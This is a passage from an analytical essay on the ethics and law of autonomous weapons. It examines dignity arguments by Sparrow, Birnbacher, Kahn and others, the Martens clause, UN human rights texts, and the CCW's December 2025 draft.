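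Sparrow therefore turned to a more modest argument, that respect is partly a matter of convention. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead soldier no suffering, but it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. An opinion survey had found strong hostility to robots authorised to kill, and Sparrow took this to mean that most people think using them treats human beings "like vermin". On this view, an officer who sends such a robot expresses disrespect, even if the robot is only a tool. Sparrow used the same reasoning against the objection that a missile does identical damage whether a robot or a helicopter crew fires it. If the robot is the officer's means of killing, the officer's weapon is the whole robot, not just the missile.

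Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves answered him in an article also called *Robots and Respect* (2016). They argued that the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory and cannot support a moral distinction. They also suggested that when a commander is permitted to send soldiers but expects robots to kill fewer civilians, sending the robots fits an ordinary understanding of respect.

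Sparrow can answer the charge that the difference is illusory by appealing to convention, which can give two physically similar acts different meanings. But this makes his objection depend on public attitudes. If people became used to the weapons, sending one would no longer express contempt. Some widely shared attitudes are also mere prejudice. Sparrow accepted that conventions change, but replied that the duty to respect an enemy is much more stable than the customs that express it. He mentioned chemical weapons, which many people once considered legitimate. That example supports a campaign to change opinion, but opinion could also shift toward accepting autonomous weapons.

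### Critics of the word

The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whom Sharkey calls the main critic of the dignity argument, agreed that autonomous weapons are dangerous but thought campaigners used the word "dignity" too loosely. He objected to using it to mean all of morality, since every wrong would then be an attack on dignity, or merely to express revulsion. He held that dignity belongs to individuals and consists of a few basic rights. His tentative list included protection from severe humiliation, a minimum of freedom, help in severe need, a minimum quality of life, and protection from being used merely as a means to others' ends.

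Birnbacher then asked whose rights an autonomous weapon would violate. He mostly excluded soldiers, because they know what war involves and may be able to opt out. Civilians usually can't leave, and living under unpredictable, hard-to-understand weapons could cause them mental pain comparable in severity to torture. But because remotely piloted drones can cause the same dread, he rejected Heyns's view that it is demeaning in itself for a machine to decide.

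Part of this is open to challenge, since many soldiers are conscripts who had no real choice, and knowing that one may die in a war is different from agreeing to every manner of death. Birnbacher also objected that the claim about delegation concerns the dignity of the human species, which he did not accept as a proper use of "dignity". Sharkey reports a reviewer's reply that each decision by a machine could instead wrong the person it concerns. This reply removes the need for a collective victim but does not explain what the individual has lost.

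Ariadna Pop, a philosopher who works as a Swiss diplomat, questioned the dignity argument on the ICRC's blog in 2018, considering two ideas of dignity. If dignity is a value that comes from people's ability to govern their own lives, then killing them against their will violates it, whether with an autonomous weapon or a rifle. She could find no explanation of why autonomous weapons are worse. If dignity is instead a high rank, once held by nobles and now shared by all human beings, then being killed by something of lower rank might be an insult. But she pointed out that a virus also ranks lower, and nobody thinks that dying of influenza violates a person's dignity. She also suspected that this second view only expresses a preference for our own species, and she recommended dropping the word "dignity" from the debate until people agree on its meaning.

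A defender of the idea of rank can fairly reply to the point about the virus that nobody sends influenza to a particular victim, whereas people build autonomous weapons and send them to kill. On this view, the insult comes from the people who hand a human being over to a machine. This saves the argument by making it about the senders, which brings it close to Sparrow's claim about what an attack expresses. Pop's two ideas of dignity concern the victims and do not address Heyns's worry about the people in whose name the machines kill.

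Sharkey compared a wider range of accounts and found them hard to reconcile. People say that concentration camps robbed prisoners of their dignity, and also that nobody can take dignity away. She resolved this by distinguishing the dignity that every human being always has from other kinds that a person can lose. A soldier killed by a missile without warning has not felt humiliated, so if the weapon violates his dignity, it must violate the kind he cannot lose, and the wrong must lie in how others treated him.

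Sharkey also applied the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities that a dignified life requires. Autonomous weapons would damage at least four of them: living to a normal age, moving about freely, living a life not blighted by fear, and having control over one's surroundings. By this measure the weapons plainly violate dignity, but so would a conventional bombing campaign. Sharkey concluded that autonomous weapons are against human dignity but are not unique in this. She supported a ban, but advised opponents of the weapons to combine dignity with arguments about the law, technology and global security.

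Sharkey did see some advantage in the word "dignity", because people react strongly to it even if they can't define it. After scientists called for a boycott of the South Korean university KAIST, its president promised to avoid research "counter to human dignity", including autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Sharkey noted that the promise sounded good, but that nobody could tell which other research it excluded.

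### The case for a duty to send the machine

In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, Kahn (2022) argued that dignity sometimes permits autonomous weapons and sometimes requires them. In his first example, an officer fighting a just war needs to capture a position, but the only soldiers available will probably attack civilians. The officer also has autonomous weapons that distinguish civilians from combatants very accurately, and Kahn thinks it is permissible to use them instead.

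In the second example, capturing the position would also prevent large-scale attacks on the basic dignity of a group of civilians. Kahn thinks the officer must send the machines in this case. In the third, well-behaved soldiers are also available, but the machines are still better at avoiding civilians. Kahn concludes that the officer should again send the machines unless there is some other reason not to.

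He took the opposing intuition seriously. He imagined a university using a robot to exterminate vermin in a derelict building, which most people would accept. He granted for the sake of argument that sending a robot to kill soldiers expresses contempt for them. But he distinguished basic from non-basic dignity. Torture, rape and enslavement violate basic dignity because they damage a person's ability to direct their own life. Expressing contempt for enemy soldiers violates only non-basic dignity because it does not by itself damage this ability. He considered failing to protect civilians a more serious wrong, so he gave priority to preventing it.

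Asaro had already proposed an answer to such examples, which is to have the machine only advise people. It could advise the guard at the checkpoint, for instance. This would often work in the third example, but not always. Sparrow observed that enemies can jam or destroy communication links, that submarines must avoid transmitting, and that some fights may become too fast for humans to react. In such conditions the officer would have to choose between the machine's judgement and the soldiers' unaided judgement. Advice would not help much in the first example either if the soldiers were unwilling to follow the law.

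Sparrow answered differently, arguing that an army may not excuse killing civilians by showing that others kill more. An attacker who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants has done wrong, even if three would be usual. This conflicts with Heyns's view that the proper comparison is with what people actually do. Sparrow also gave little weight to the possibility that civilians might prefer the machines, since they do not consent freely when an army threatens them with something worse. His answer is somewhat persuasive when the army could stay at home, but less so in Kahn's second example, where the officer is trying to protect people and staying at home would abandon them.

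The distinction between basic and non-basic dignity is the weakest part of Kahn's argument, and he admitted that he had only sketched it. By treating contempt as an addition to the killing, he assumed part of what he needed to prove. Heyns and Asaro thought that killing without a human decision is a different kind of killing. If they are right, the soldiers at Point Delta suffer more than an insult. But their supporters would still have to explain why this wrong to combatants outweighs the lives of civilians, as they would in the case of the three drivers at the checkpoint.

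Kahn's conclusion also depends on how well the machines perform. He wrote in July 2022 that there were few if any settings where machines could be expected to tell civilians from combatants consistently better than well-trained, conscientious soldiers, and he accepted that using primitive machines could violate dignity. In practice, he and opponents of the weapons disagree about research. The opponents think dignity requires governments to stop developing the weapons, while Kahn thinks it gives them a reason to continue.

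### One victim or 100,000

If the wrong lies in how each person dies, an attack in which machines kill 100,000 people contains 100,000 such wrongs, and it is worse than a single killing only because it contains more of them. If human pilots deliberately bombed a city and killed the same number, this wrong might not occur at all. Supporters of the dignity argument would still condemn the bombing, but for other reasons.

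Dignity is therefore a firm basis for the objection to delegation, because it applies to the first victim, doesn't depend on a forecast, and can't be answered by a government's promise to use only a few machines. For the same reasons, it is a weak basis for warning of catastrophe. The claims about objects, understanding and appeal don't make 100,000 deaths more likely or give governments a special reason to prevent them.

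The argument also misses dangers in which machines do not target people. In *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini point out that objections to autonomous weapons are not limited to lethal ones, because others may also threaten peace and global stability. According to Sharkey, they noted that machines that destroyed only buildings or infrastructure could still be destabilising. Tamburrini gave the example of swarms that destroy a country's nuclear forces before it can retaliate, which would give both sides a reason to strike first. If the swarm targeted only missiles and submarines, and a human ordered the nuclear attack that followed, millions could die without a machine having targeted a person.

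Some writers reply that mass killing by machine is a distinct affront to humanity. They need to show what the affront consists of, beyond the number of dead. One possibility is that humanity as a whole has dignity. Sharkey reports that people speak of the dignity of the species, mostly in debates about subjects such as human cloning, but Birnbacher rejects the idea and other philosophers doubt that it is useful. The law of genocide offers a better model. It treats genocide as a separate crime because of the killers' intent to destroy a group, not the number of victims. But an army could use machines for mass killing without that intent, so the affront would have to lie in the method itself.

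*Crimes of Dispassion*, by Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise the people who use them as well as the victims. Two other processes make this worse among the users: authorisation, in which people kill because an authority has approved it, and routinisation, in which killing becomes an ordinary task. Renic and Schwarz think the technology strengthens all three processes and erodes moral restraint. If so, how people are killed affects how many are killed, because each killing makes the next one easier. The claim that a society degrades itself by using these weapons is then also a warning about systematic killing.

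The most promising way to extend the dignity argument is to claim that machines weaken restraint, but this makes the argument depend on a question of fact. Machines may or may not weaken restraint more than human bureaucracies do, and armies have carried out routine massacres without robots. *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, in The Strategy Bridge, raises the possibility that taking human beings out of war might make it less cruel. Renic and Schwarz reply that those who defend the weapons as more humane too often rely on an abstract and idealised picture of them. In *Robots and Respect Revisited*, Sparrow also extends his discussion from autonomous weapon systems to autonomous military operations, in which a single human decision could lead to a great many deaths.

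Heyns also regarded autonomous weapons as a test of how much power people should transfer to machines in general, including in courts, government and the distribution of resources. He thought that replacing human decisions would undermine what makes life valuable. His version of dignity therefore covers a gradual loss of human control, even if nobody dies. It would not help much with the danger that two automated forces might start a war by accident, since the main wrong would be the war itself rather than a violation of dignity.

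### The Martens clause

Campaigners who want to turn these moral claims into law usually rely on the Martens clause, which dates from the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. The modern version, in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, applies the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience to combatants as well as civilians. Including combatants helps the campaigners' case because the rule of distinction gives little protection to a soldier whom a machine has correctly identified as a combatant.

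Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic based an entire report, *Heed the Call* (2018), on the clause. The report argues that fully autonomous weapons would violate both standards. It takes the principles of humanity to require people to treat others humanely and to respect human life and dignity, which it says a machine without compassion or judgement could not do. As evidence of public conscience, it cites opinion surveys and the objections of experts and governments. The argument from humanity relies on the claims about objects and understanding. The argument from public conscience resembles Sparrow's argument from convention, and would likewise weaken if opinion changed.

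Governments can answer that the clause applies only where there is no specific law, and that the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution already govern these weapons. Campaigners reply that those rules concern the effects of an attack, not whether a machine may decide to make it. Lawyers also disagree about whether the clause can prohibit a weapon by itself or only helps them interpret other rules. Even if it only helps with interpretation, the clause gives states a recognised reason to write a new treaty. According to Sharkey, the philosopher Patrick Lin, whose testimony Defense One published, concluded that the meaning of both the clause and dignity needed more work.

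Anderson and Waxman, the law professors who defended the weapons, had complained that the objection to delegation rests on a moral principle that people either accept or do not. Asaro tried to avoid relying on such a principle by arguing that humanitarian law already requires a human decision. Under the ICRC's guidance, for example, a civilian's loss of protection depends on whether an act would cause enough harm, whether it would do so directly, and whether the person meant to support one side. Asaro thought that only humans could interpret such tests, and that the law therefore assumes human combatants. But the people who wrote the rules knew of no other kind of combatant, so their assumption is weak evidence that they meant to exclude machines.

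The Martens Clause could in principle address mass killing better than claims about individual dignity do, since a massacre offends both humanity and public conscience whatever the method. The case of nuclear weapons suggests its limits. In its 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice confirmed that the clause applied to nuclear weapons, but could not decide whether a state would break the law by using them in extreme self-defence, with its survival at stake.

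## Texts of the human rights bodies since 2014

After governments moved the discussion of autonomous weapons to the CCW, Heyns tried to keep the subject before the Human Rights Council too. In his annual report of 1 April 2014 (A/HRC/26/36), he argued that the weapons were as much a human rights issue as a disarmament issue, and urged the Council to remain engaged. On 6 August he reported to the General Assembly (A/69/265) that the weapons threatened the right to life and human dignity in policing as well as in war, and asked human rights and disarmament bodies for a coherent response. When he objected in 2013 to delegating lethal decisions to machines, he did not use the word "dignity". He began using it in his UN reports only after the main talks had moved to the CCW, where it had little influence.

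*A Hazard to Human Rights*, by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic, ends with a chronology from 2013 to early 2025. It summarises most of the experts' reports discussed below.

### From a moratorium to a prohibition

In February 2016 Heyns and Maina Kiai, the special rapporteur on freedom of peaceful assembly, gave the Council a joint report on policing demonstrations (A/HRC/31/66). They recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons "that require no meaningful human control". They said police should use remotely controlled force only "with the greatest caution" and that officers should "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force".

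In September 2016, Heyns repeated the demand for a ban to the General Assembly and extended it to war (A/71/372). He argued that weapons without meaningful human control over their critical functions, the selection and attack of targets, would violate the rights to life and dignity and leave nobody accountable. In 2013 he had asked only for moratoria until states agreed on rules. His new demand was stricter but applied to fewer weapons, because it did not cover systems under meaningful human control. Neither report is binding on governments.

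The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors the African Charter, had taken a similar position in November 2015. In its General Comment No. 3, on the right to life, it wrote that any machine autonomy in selecting human targets or using force should be subject to meaningful human control. This is a simpler test than the one the UN Human Rights Committee set in 2018, because a government cannot meet it by showing that its machine performs well. In February 2021 the African Commission called for a study of artificial intelligence, robotics and human rights in Africa. It also made a submission to the UN Secretary-General's report on the implications for international peace and security, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025). At least one human rights body has therefore taken part in a process about security between states.

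### Demonstrations, borders and disability

In General Comment No. 37 (2020), on the right of peaceful assembly, the UN Human Rights Committee wrote that fully autonomous weapons able to use lethal force against participants "must never be used for law enforcement during an assembly". The Committee's earlier comment on the right to life had made an exception for weapons shown to comply with the law, but General Comment No. 37 makes none. Because the Committee was interpreting a treaty that binds the states that have joined it, the sentence has more legal weight than a rapporteur's recommendation.

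The Committee's sentence covers only lethal force, so it might not apply to a machine that fired tear gas or rubber bullets. In a June 2020 report (A/HRC/44/24), Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, repeated the rapporteurs' advice and applied it to "lethal or less-lethal force".

Other experts addressed autonomous weapons within their own mandates. E. Tendayi Achiume, the special rapporteur on racism, warned in 2020 that states might deploy them at their borders, where the harm would fall heavily on refugees, migrants and stateless people. Gerard Quinn, the special rapporteur on disability, doubted that the weapons could distinguish a disabled person's assistive device, facial expression or emotional reaction from a threat. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, the special rapporteur on counter-terrorism, called in 2023 for a global prohibition. In a 2024 general recommendation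 on health, the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination wrote that the weapons increased the risk of "systematizing racial bias and dehumanising their targets".

Morris Tidball-Binz, a later holder of Heyns's mandate, devoted a paper to autonomous weapons in April 2024 (A/HRC/56/CRP.5). He called for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and regulate the rest, which is close to what the ICRC and the campaign propose. He also asked governments to pledge not to use the weapons at home, which each could do without waiting for the CCW. He discussed the weapons' spread to non-state actors too, but as something that would make the human rights problems worse.

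### Resolution 51/22

On 7 October 2022, the UN Human Rights Council adopted *Human rights implications of new and emerging technologies in the military domain* (2022) as resolution 51/22, without a vote and after oral revisions. Austria, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Panama, Peru and Uruguay, none of them a Council member at the time, had submitted the draft a week earlier.

The draft refers to new military technologies in general and singles out "certain forms of automated decision-making", but does not name autonomous weapons. In the preamble, the sponsors derived human rights from human dignity and called it imperative that "the human element remains central in the use of force". They warned that the technologies could reproduce discrimination and have unpredictable results, and that non-state actors might acquire and misuse them. They also recalled that peace and security, development and human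 rights depend on one another. *UN HRC 51*, a summary by the European civil society organisation ECNL, shows that the wording about bias and unpredictability remained after the oral revisions.

None of these concerns led to a rule. The operative part of the draft only asks the Council's Advisory Committee for a study and keeps the subject on the agenda. Unlike the CCW, the Council could have gone further over a minority's objections. UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Adopts Six Resolutions* (2022) reports that the Council appointed a special rapporteur on Russia the same morning with only 17 votes in favour, 6 against and 24 abstentions. The sponsors may have chosen a modest request to avoid such a vote. The Council adopted the resolution by consensus, which was of some use later, when the preamble to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) noted it.

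### The Advisory Committee's study

The Advisory Committee is a group of 18 independent experts who do research for the Council. It published a draft in February 2025 and the final study on 14 July (A/HRC/60/63), after receiving 22 replies to a questionnaire. Contributors had widened the study's scope beyond the battlefield. The NHRI Digital Rights Alliance's *Protecting Human Rights from Military Technologies*, a submission from staff of national human rights institutions, predicted that police forces, border guards and prisons would use military technology. Privacy International's *PI submission on human rights implications of new and emerging technologies* described the line between military and civilian technology as increasingly blurred.

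The UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee (2025) defined the military domain to include security forces and decided to examine each technology from design to use. It warned that algorithms for classifying and targeting people reduce human life to data, and that this makes arbitrary or disproportionate force more likely. It called human control one of the main concerns and wrote that there was agreement on the need for control over autonomous weapons but no specific international standard to secure it. It recorded three positions on the Martens clause: that the clause supports a ban, that it supports only regulation, and that its legal value is doubtful.

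Two of the committee's points go beyond both the law of war and the usual rights concerns. The committee noted that countries of the global South often have no part in developing the technology, although their populations may suffer more than others from its use. Alston had made much the same complaint in 2010. The committee also connected the right to a healthy environment to the high energy use of military artificial intelligence and its dependence on nickel, cobalt and graphite.

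States discussed the study at the Council on 25 September 2025. India took note of it, recalled its earlier concerns, and argued that the subject belonged in the CCW (Permanent Mission of India, Geneva, *Statement by India under Agenda Item 5*, 2025). India, a Council member in 2022, had let resolution 51/22 pass without a vote. It could accept a study more easily than a competing forum where it had no veto.

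### "A Hazard to Human Rights"

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic published *A Hazard to Human Rights* on 28 April 2025, two weeks before the General Assembly's first consultations on autonomous weapons. The paper covers the right to life, the right to a remedy and human dignity, which the two organizations had also covered in 2014, and adds peaceful assembly, non-discrimination and privacy.

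Human Rights Watch made two arguments about assembly. The first is that a machine could mistake peaceful demonstrators for violent ones. Police may use force to disperse an assembly only in exceptional cases, when it is violent or unlawful, and may never use firearms to disperse a peaceful one. A crowd that pushes and shoves is not necessarily violent. Peaceful demonstrators may wear helmets or gas masks, or carry mock weapons as part of their message. A machine would have to distinguish them from attackers, and distinguish a person who hits back in self-defence from the one who started the fight. This is the argument about distinction applied to policing instead of war, and better machines would weaken it in the same way.

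The second argument is that fear of the machines might keep people from demonstrating, even if the machines never fired, and that accurate machines might frighten them more. Human Rights Watch quotes Asaro's warning that the threat of automated violence could "keep tyrants in power" with little or no bloodshed. Armed police can frighten demonstrators too, so the argument needs a reason why machines are worse. Heyns had given one in 2013, when he observed that robots do not question their commanders. A ruler can therefore frighten people more with robots than with police who might refuse to shoot.

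The chapter on discrimination relies mostly on evidence from civilian software. In one test of three commercial systems that guessed people's gender from their faces, the error rate for light-skinned men was at most 0.8 per cent. For darker-skinned women it was over 20 per cent in one system and over 34 per cent in the other two. A system's average accuracy can therefore hide large differences between groups, but guessing gender from a face is a different task from recognising a fighter. A more relevant test involved a model that a weapon could use. The model would have attacked a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair because it predicted that wheelchairs would move forwards, and additional data only increased its confidence.

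Errors could also fall more heavily on groups that armies already regard as dangerous. A system trained on military records full of male soldiers might mistake too many young men for combatants. But discrimination means treating some groups worse than others, so a machine that misidentified everyone at the same high rate would not discriminate. The discrimination argument adds to the case against weapons that make mistakes, but it gives no reason to reject a weapon that made very few and spread them evenly.

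The privacy argument begins with the development of the weapons. Weapons that use artificial intelligence to recognise people need data about people for training and testing, and Human Rights Watch expects most of it to come from mass surveillance. Governments may interfere with privacy only when this is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. Human Rights Watch argues that collecting the data fails this test, partly because the weapons would violate other rights and so developing them may not be a legitimate aim. That reason will persuade only readers who already accept that the weapons would violate those rights. The privacy objection also has little force against a weapon such as the Harpy, which searches for radars. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that privacy can conflict with non-discrimination, because gathering more data to reduce errors could mean watching marginalised groups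 more closely.

Policing takes up much of the chapters on life and assembly, while borders appear only in passing, mainly in references to Achiume's reports. Bonnie Docherty, the lead author, gave borders more prominence in the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's press release, *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). She predicted that states would use the weapons for law enforcement and border control as well as war.

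### The New York consultations of May 2025

In Reaching Critical Will's *AWS Diplomacy Report* (2025), Docherty hoped that the consultations would revive a discussion that the CCW's parties had narrowed to humanitarian law. The editorial in the same issue names Russia, Israel, India, Australia, South Korea and the United States among the states that blocked negotiations, and says that some of them tried to exclude human rights law, criminal law and ethics from the CCW talks.

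Officials from 96 countries, including at least two dozen that had not joined the CCW, attended the meeting on 12 and 13 May. Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban ‘Killer Robots’* (2025) reports that Algeria said the weapons "fundamentally challenge the right to life" because they take human judgement out of decisions to kill. Ireland and El Salvador also considered the weapons incompatible with that right. Austria, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Guatemala were among the countries worried about accountability.

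Algeria's objection is closer to Heyns's argument about deliberation than to Human Rights Watch's main argument, that machines would judge badly. Human Rights Watch does not name any state that raised assembly, privacy or discrimination, the three subjects it had added since 2014. Its account is a press release, and it was handing out its own report at the meeting, so it had good reason to mention any state that did. The states it does name may have held their views for years, so the order of events is not evidence that the report persuaded them.

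The programme had separate sessions on humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical questions. Acheson (2025), in *AWS Diplomacy Report, Vol. 2, No. 2*, called the discussion "expansive". Human rights came up in the legal session and did not take time from the security session.

### Software that recommends targets

By 2026 Human Rights Watch was also campaigning about software that helps people choose targets. In June governments met in Geneva for informal exchanges on military artificial intelligence that the General Assembly had mandated in resolution 80/58. *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch's briefing for that meeting, expressly leaves out autonomous weapons, for which the organisation wants a separate treaty. It calls for an immediate moratorium on using any artificial intelligence system as the basis for targeting decisions,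 until states have rules on data, reliability and meaningful human control.

The briefing makes three main complaints. Armies adopt the systems faster than anyone can test them. The systems allow so many attacks so quickly that soldiers cannot take proper precautions, and a commander who creates this time pressure should not be able to use it as an excuse. People tend to trust the software's output even when it is wrong. Human Rights Watch cites reporting by +972 Magazine on Lavender, an Israeli system that listed tens of thousands of suspected members of armed groups in Gaza. Intelligence officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name, often checking only that the target was a man.

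Israel's Lavender targeting system would fall outside a treaty on autonomous weapons because a person approved each strike. Human Rights Watch therefore asks states to ensure that decisions to kill are not "de facto automated". It bases most of this argument on humanitarian law. A shorter section near the end lists the rights to life, privacy, non-discrimination, expression, assembly, dignity and remedy.

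### Wider or narrower

The table compares the main texts with the six strands of concern. For the rapporteurs' reports, a dash means Human Rights Watch's chronology has nothing on the point.

| Text | Wrongful killing | Delegation to machines | Accountability | Domestic repression | Mass killing by few people | Arms races, escalation, loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heyns, August 2014 | Right to life | Dignity | – | Use in policing | – | – |
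| Heyns and Kiai, February 2016 | Limits on police force | Ban without human control | – | Main subject | – | Control of each use of force |
| Heyns, September 2016 | Right to life | Ban without human control | A reason for the ban | – | – | Control of critical functions |
| General Comment 37, 2020 | – | Human intervention required | – | Absolute ban at assemblies | – | – |
| Draft of resolution 51/22, 2022 | Bias, unpredictable outcomes | Human element "central" | Preamble | – | Misuse by non-state actors | Peace and security recalled in general terms |
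| Tidball-Binz, 2024 | Right to life | Dignity, ban on weapons aimed at people | Yes | Pledge against domestic use | Spread to non-state actors | Proliferation |
| *A Hazard to Human Rights*, 2025 | Main subject | Chapter on dignity | Chapter on remedy | Chapter on assembly | – | "Security" named in lists |
| Advisory Committee study, paragraphs 1–28, 2025 | Arbitrary force, bias | People reduced to data | Opaque systems | Mass surveillance | – | Unequal power between states |
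| Human Rights Watch briefing, 2026 | Main subject | No "de facto" automation | Access to remedy | Assembly named in a list | Scale of attacks | Lower barriers to force, in one sentence |

The claim that rights language widened the subject is correct for policing and peacetime surveillance, which humanitarian law does not cover. The Berlin signatories had not mentioned domestic repression, but ten years later it was the subject of the UN Human Rights Committee's only unconditional prohibition. The claim is weaker for discrimination, because humanitarian law has its own rule against "adverse distinction" on grounds such as race or sex. The widening happened mostly in texts by independent experts. Governments that spoke in human rights terms in New York are on record as raising the right to life and accountability, both of which Heyns had covered in 2013.

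It is harder to show that rights language drew attention away from the large-scale risks. The table's last column has few entries, and "control" in these texts nearly always means control over a particular use of force. But rights language drew attention away only if someone dropped those risks to write about rights, and most of these experts had no mandate to write about them. A rapporteur on disability, for example, would not be expected to discuss nuclear stability. Heyns is a better test, since he had opened his 2013 report with the resort to war, and the chronology records nothing on that subject in his later reports. Yet he gave autonomous weapons only four paragraphs in each of his 2014 reports and nine in September 2016. Human Rights Watch also compiled the chronology to show concern for human rights, so its summaries could easily omit a sentence about arms races.

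Because Human Rights Watch chooses its own subjects, its choices are the best evidence that the concern narrowed. In October 2013 it put the danger of a robotic arms race ahead of the protection of civilians. *A Hazard to Human Rights* said that human rights were not the only way to frame the problem, but mentioned security threats without explaining them. The organization's 2026 briefing was for a process about international peace and security, yet none of its recommendations concerns arms races or escalation between states. The briefing describes governments rushing to adopt the technology, but its objection is that hurried armies cannot foresee what their systems will do to civilians, which would not apply to an arms race between two rivals that tested their systems thoroughly.

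All three of the briefing's main complaints rest on humanitarian law, so rights language was not the primary cause in that case. One of the demands that follows from them could still reduce the danger of escalation. To protect civilians, Human Rights Watch wants the speed and scale of military systems kept within what their users can understand. The same limit would give opposing armies more time to notice that a fight was escalating.

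## Texts of the disarmament negotiations, 2018 to 2026

The human rights bodies could mostly only advise governments, whereas the parties to the CCW can bind themselves. The parties' experts began agreeing on texts about autonomous weapons in 2018. Neither the guiding principles they completed in 2019 nor the draft they had reached by December 2025 mentions human rights, the right to life or dignity. The texts express some of the fears behind those terms in other words, but some of that wording later disappeared too.

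### The guiding principles

In August 2018 the Group of Governmental Experts agreed on ten principles, in which Rosert and Sauer found no reference to dignity. The group added an eleventh in 2019, and the CCW's parties endorsed all eleven that November.

The principles are firmest on accountability. They require people to keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. This requirement differs from the objection to delegation, since an officer who switches on a weapon for six hours can be answerable for everything it does without having chosen any of its victims. Under the principle added in 2019, "human-machine interaction" should keep the use of the weapons lawful. But the interaction may take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life, so a government could argue that its engineers had supplied some of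 it years before an attack.

Under another principle, states that develop or acquire the weapons should consider hacking, acquisition by terrorist groups and "the risk of proliferation". This is a light duty, and the experts did not mention arms races or escalation between states. They mentioned ethics only in the introduction to the list, where they wrote that relevant ethical perspectives should guide their work.

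By 2023 the experts had moved on to restricting how the weapons are used. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, they concluded that states should limit the weapons' types of targets and the duration and scope of their operations, and should not deploy systems that cannot comply with international law.

### Four resolutions in New York

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, 78/241, in December 2023, over opposition from Russia, India and others. In the preamble, governments affirmed that international human rights law applies to the weapons, alongside the UN Charter and humanitarian law. They also expressed concern about an emerging arms race, a lower threshold for conflict, and proliferation, including to non-state actors. They did not mention the right to life or dignity.

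The preamble only mentions these larger fears, but the operative part opened a process in which states could raise all of them. It asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on the humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical questions and on the role of humans in the use of force. Resolution 79/62 extended the process in 2024 by convening the New York consultations of May 2025, and resolution 80/57 followed in 2025. The Assembly has dealt with nuclear command and with wider military uses of artificial intelligence in separate resolutions.

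In October 2026 the First Committee approved a resolution that went further. According to an ICRC statement reported by Anews, 163 states used it to call for negotiating an instrument.

The preamble to the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons mentions both human rights and an arms race, which is some evidence that human rights language did not drive out talk of arms races. The CCW's experts mentioned neither in their draft of December 2025.

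### What the December 2025 draft would have done

The Group of Governmental Experts worked from a "rolling text", which its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised during the talks. The *Rolling text* (2025) of 18 December records wording on which the experts had provisionally reached consensus, but states that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed. It defines a lethal autonomous weapons system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. The definition still applies if a person set the parameters of the target, or if the weapon only injures people or destroys objects. Covering weapons that only destroy objects answers part of the criticism that the word "lethal" left out machines that attack infrastructure.

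The draft prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering, or cannot otherwise be used in compliance with humanitarian law. It also prohibits using any autonomous weapon to attack civilians, or when its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as that law requires. Most of these prohibitions restate existing law. They address the fear of wrongful killing about as well as humanitarian law already did, and they add no protection for enemy soldiers whom a machine identifies correctly.

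Five clauses come closer to the other fears.

The Martens-type clause follows the wording of the preamble of the 1980 convention. Anyone can still cite it to make the moral argument, but governments had accepted the same sentence for 45 years without agreeing that it forbids any particular weapon.

The clause on ethics is even shorter. States should operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, which includes having a human assess the legal obligations and "ensuring due regard for ethical considerations". This is the closest the draft comes to addressing dignity. A commander could comply by considering the ethics of delegating a killing and still choosing to delegate it. Such a clause can hardly replace the dignity objection, because people who hold that objection think no amount of consideration makes the delegation acceptable.

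Under a third clause, states are to limit the scale of an operation, including the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements the weapons can undertake by themselves. This is the only part of the draft that directly concerns mass killing. Its stated purpose is to let the people responsible anticipate and control the effects, but it sets no figures. If an army released 5,000 small drones over an enemy division, each programmed to strike once within ten minutes and then shut down, each drone would be tightly limited. Whether the operation as a whole was too large would depend on whether its commanders could foresee the result, and they might be able to foresee it accurately.

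Under the fourth clause, a system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning while in use. This is the provision most plainly about machines escaping human control. It would stop a weapon sent against radars from learning to attack trucks, but it would not stop two opposing systems from escalating a fight while each stayed within the parameters its own side had set.

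The deactivation clause could reduce that danger, because commanders who could switch their weapons off in time might interrupt an accidental exchange. But under the draft, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapons in a timely manner "and/or" that the weapons destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. A loitering munition that no one can recall therefore seems to comply if it blows itself up when its fuel runs low.

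All except the Martens-type clause are things that states "should" do. The draft uses stronger verbs for accountability, which has its own section. States must ensure individual accountability for using the weapons, take steps to prevent and suppress violations, and have effective procedures to investigate incidents. The draft preserves accountability better than the other five strands, but it does not give victims a right to reparations, which Human Rights Watch had sought through the right to a remedy. The draft also asks states to reduce unintended bias, including in data, which partly addresses the concern about discrimination without using the word "discrimination".

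Two other provisions later became important. Under one, states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law, except small numbers for training and countermeasures. This would have slowed the spread of unlawful weapons only, leaving rival states free to pursue an arms race with lawful ones. Under the other, states should restrict the weapons to a defined perimeter and to "military objects", which, read literally, excludes people as targets.

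The draft does not mention domestic repression. It refers to parties to an armed conflict, and its definition opens with a bracketed phrase that limits the definition to the scope of the CCW.

### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate" control

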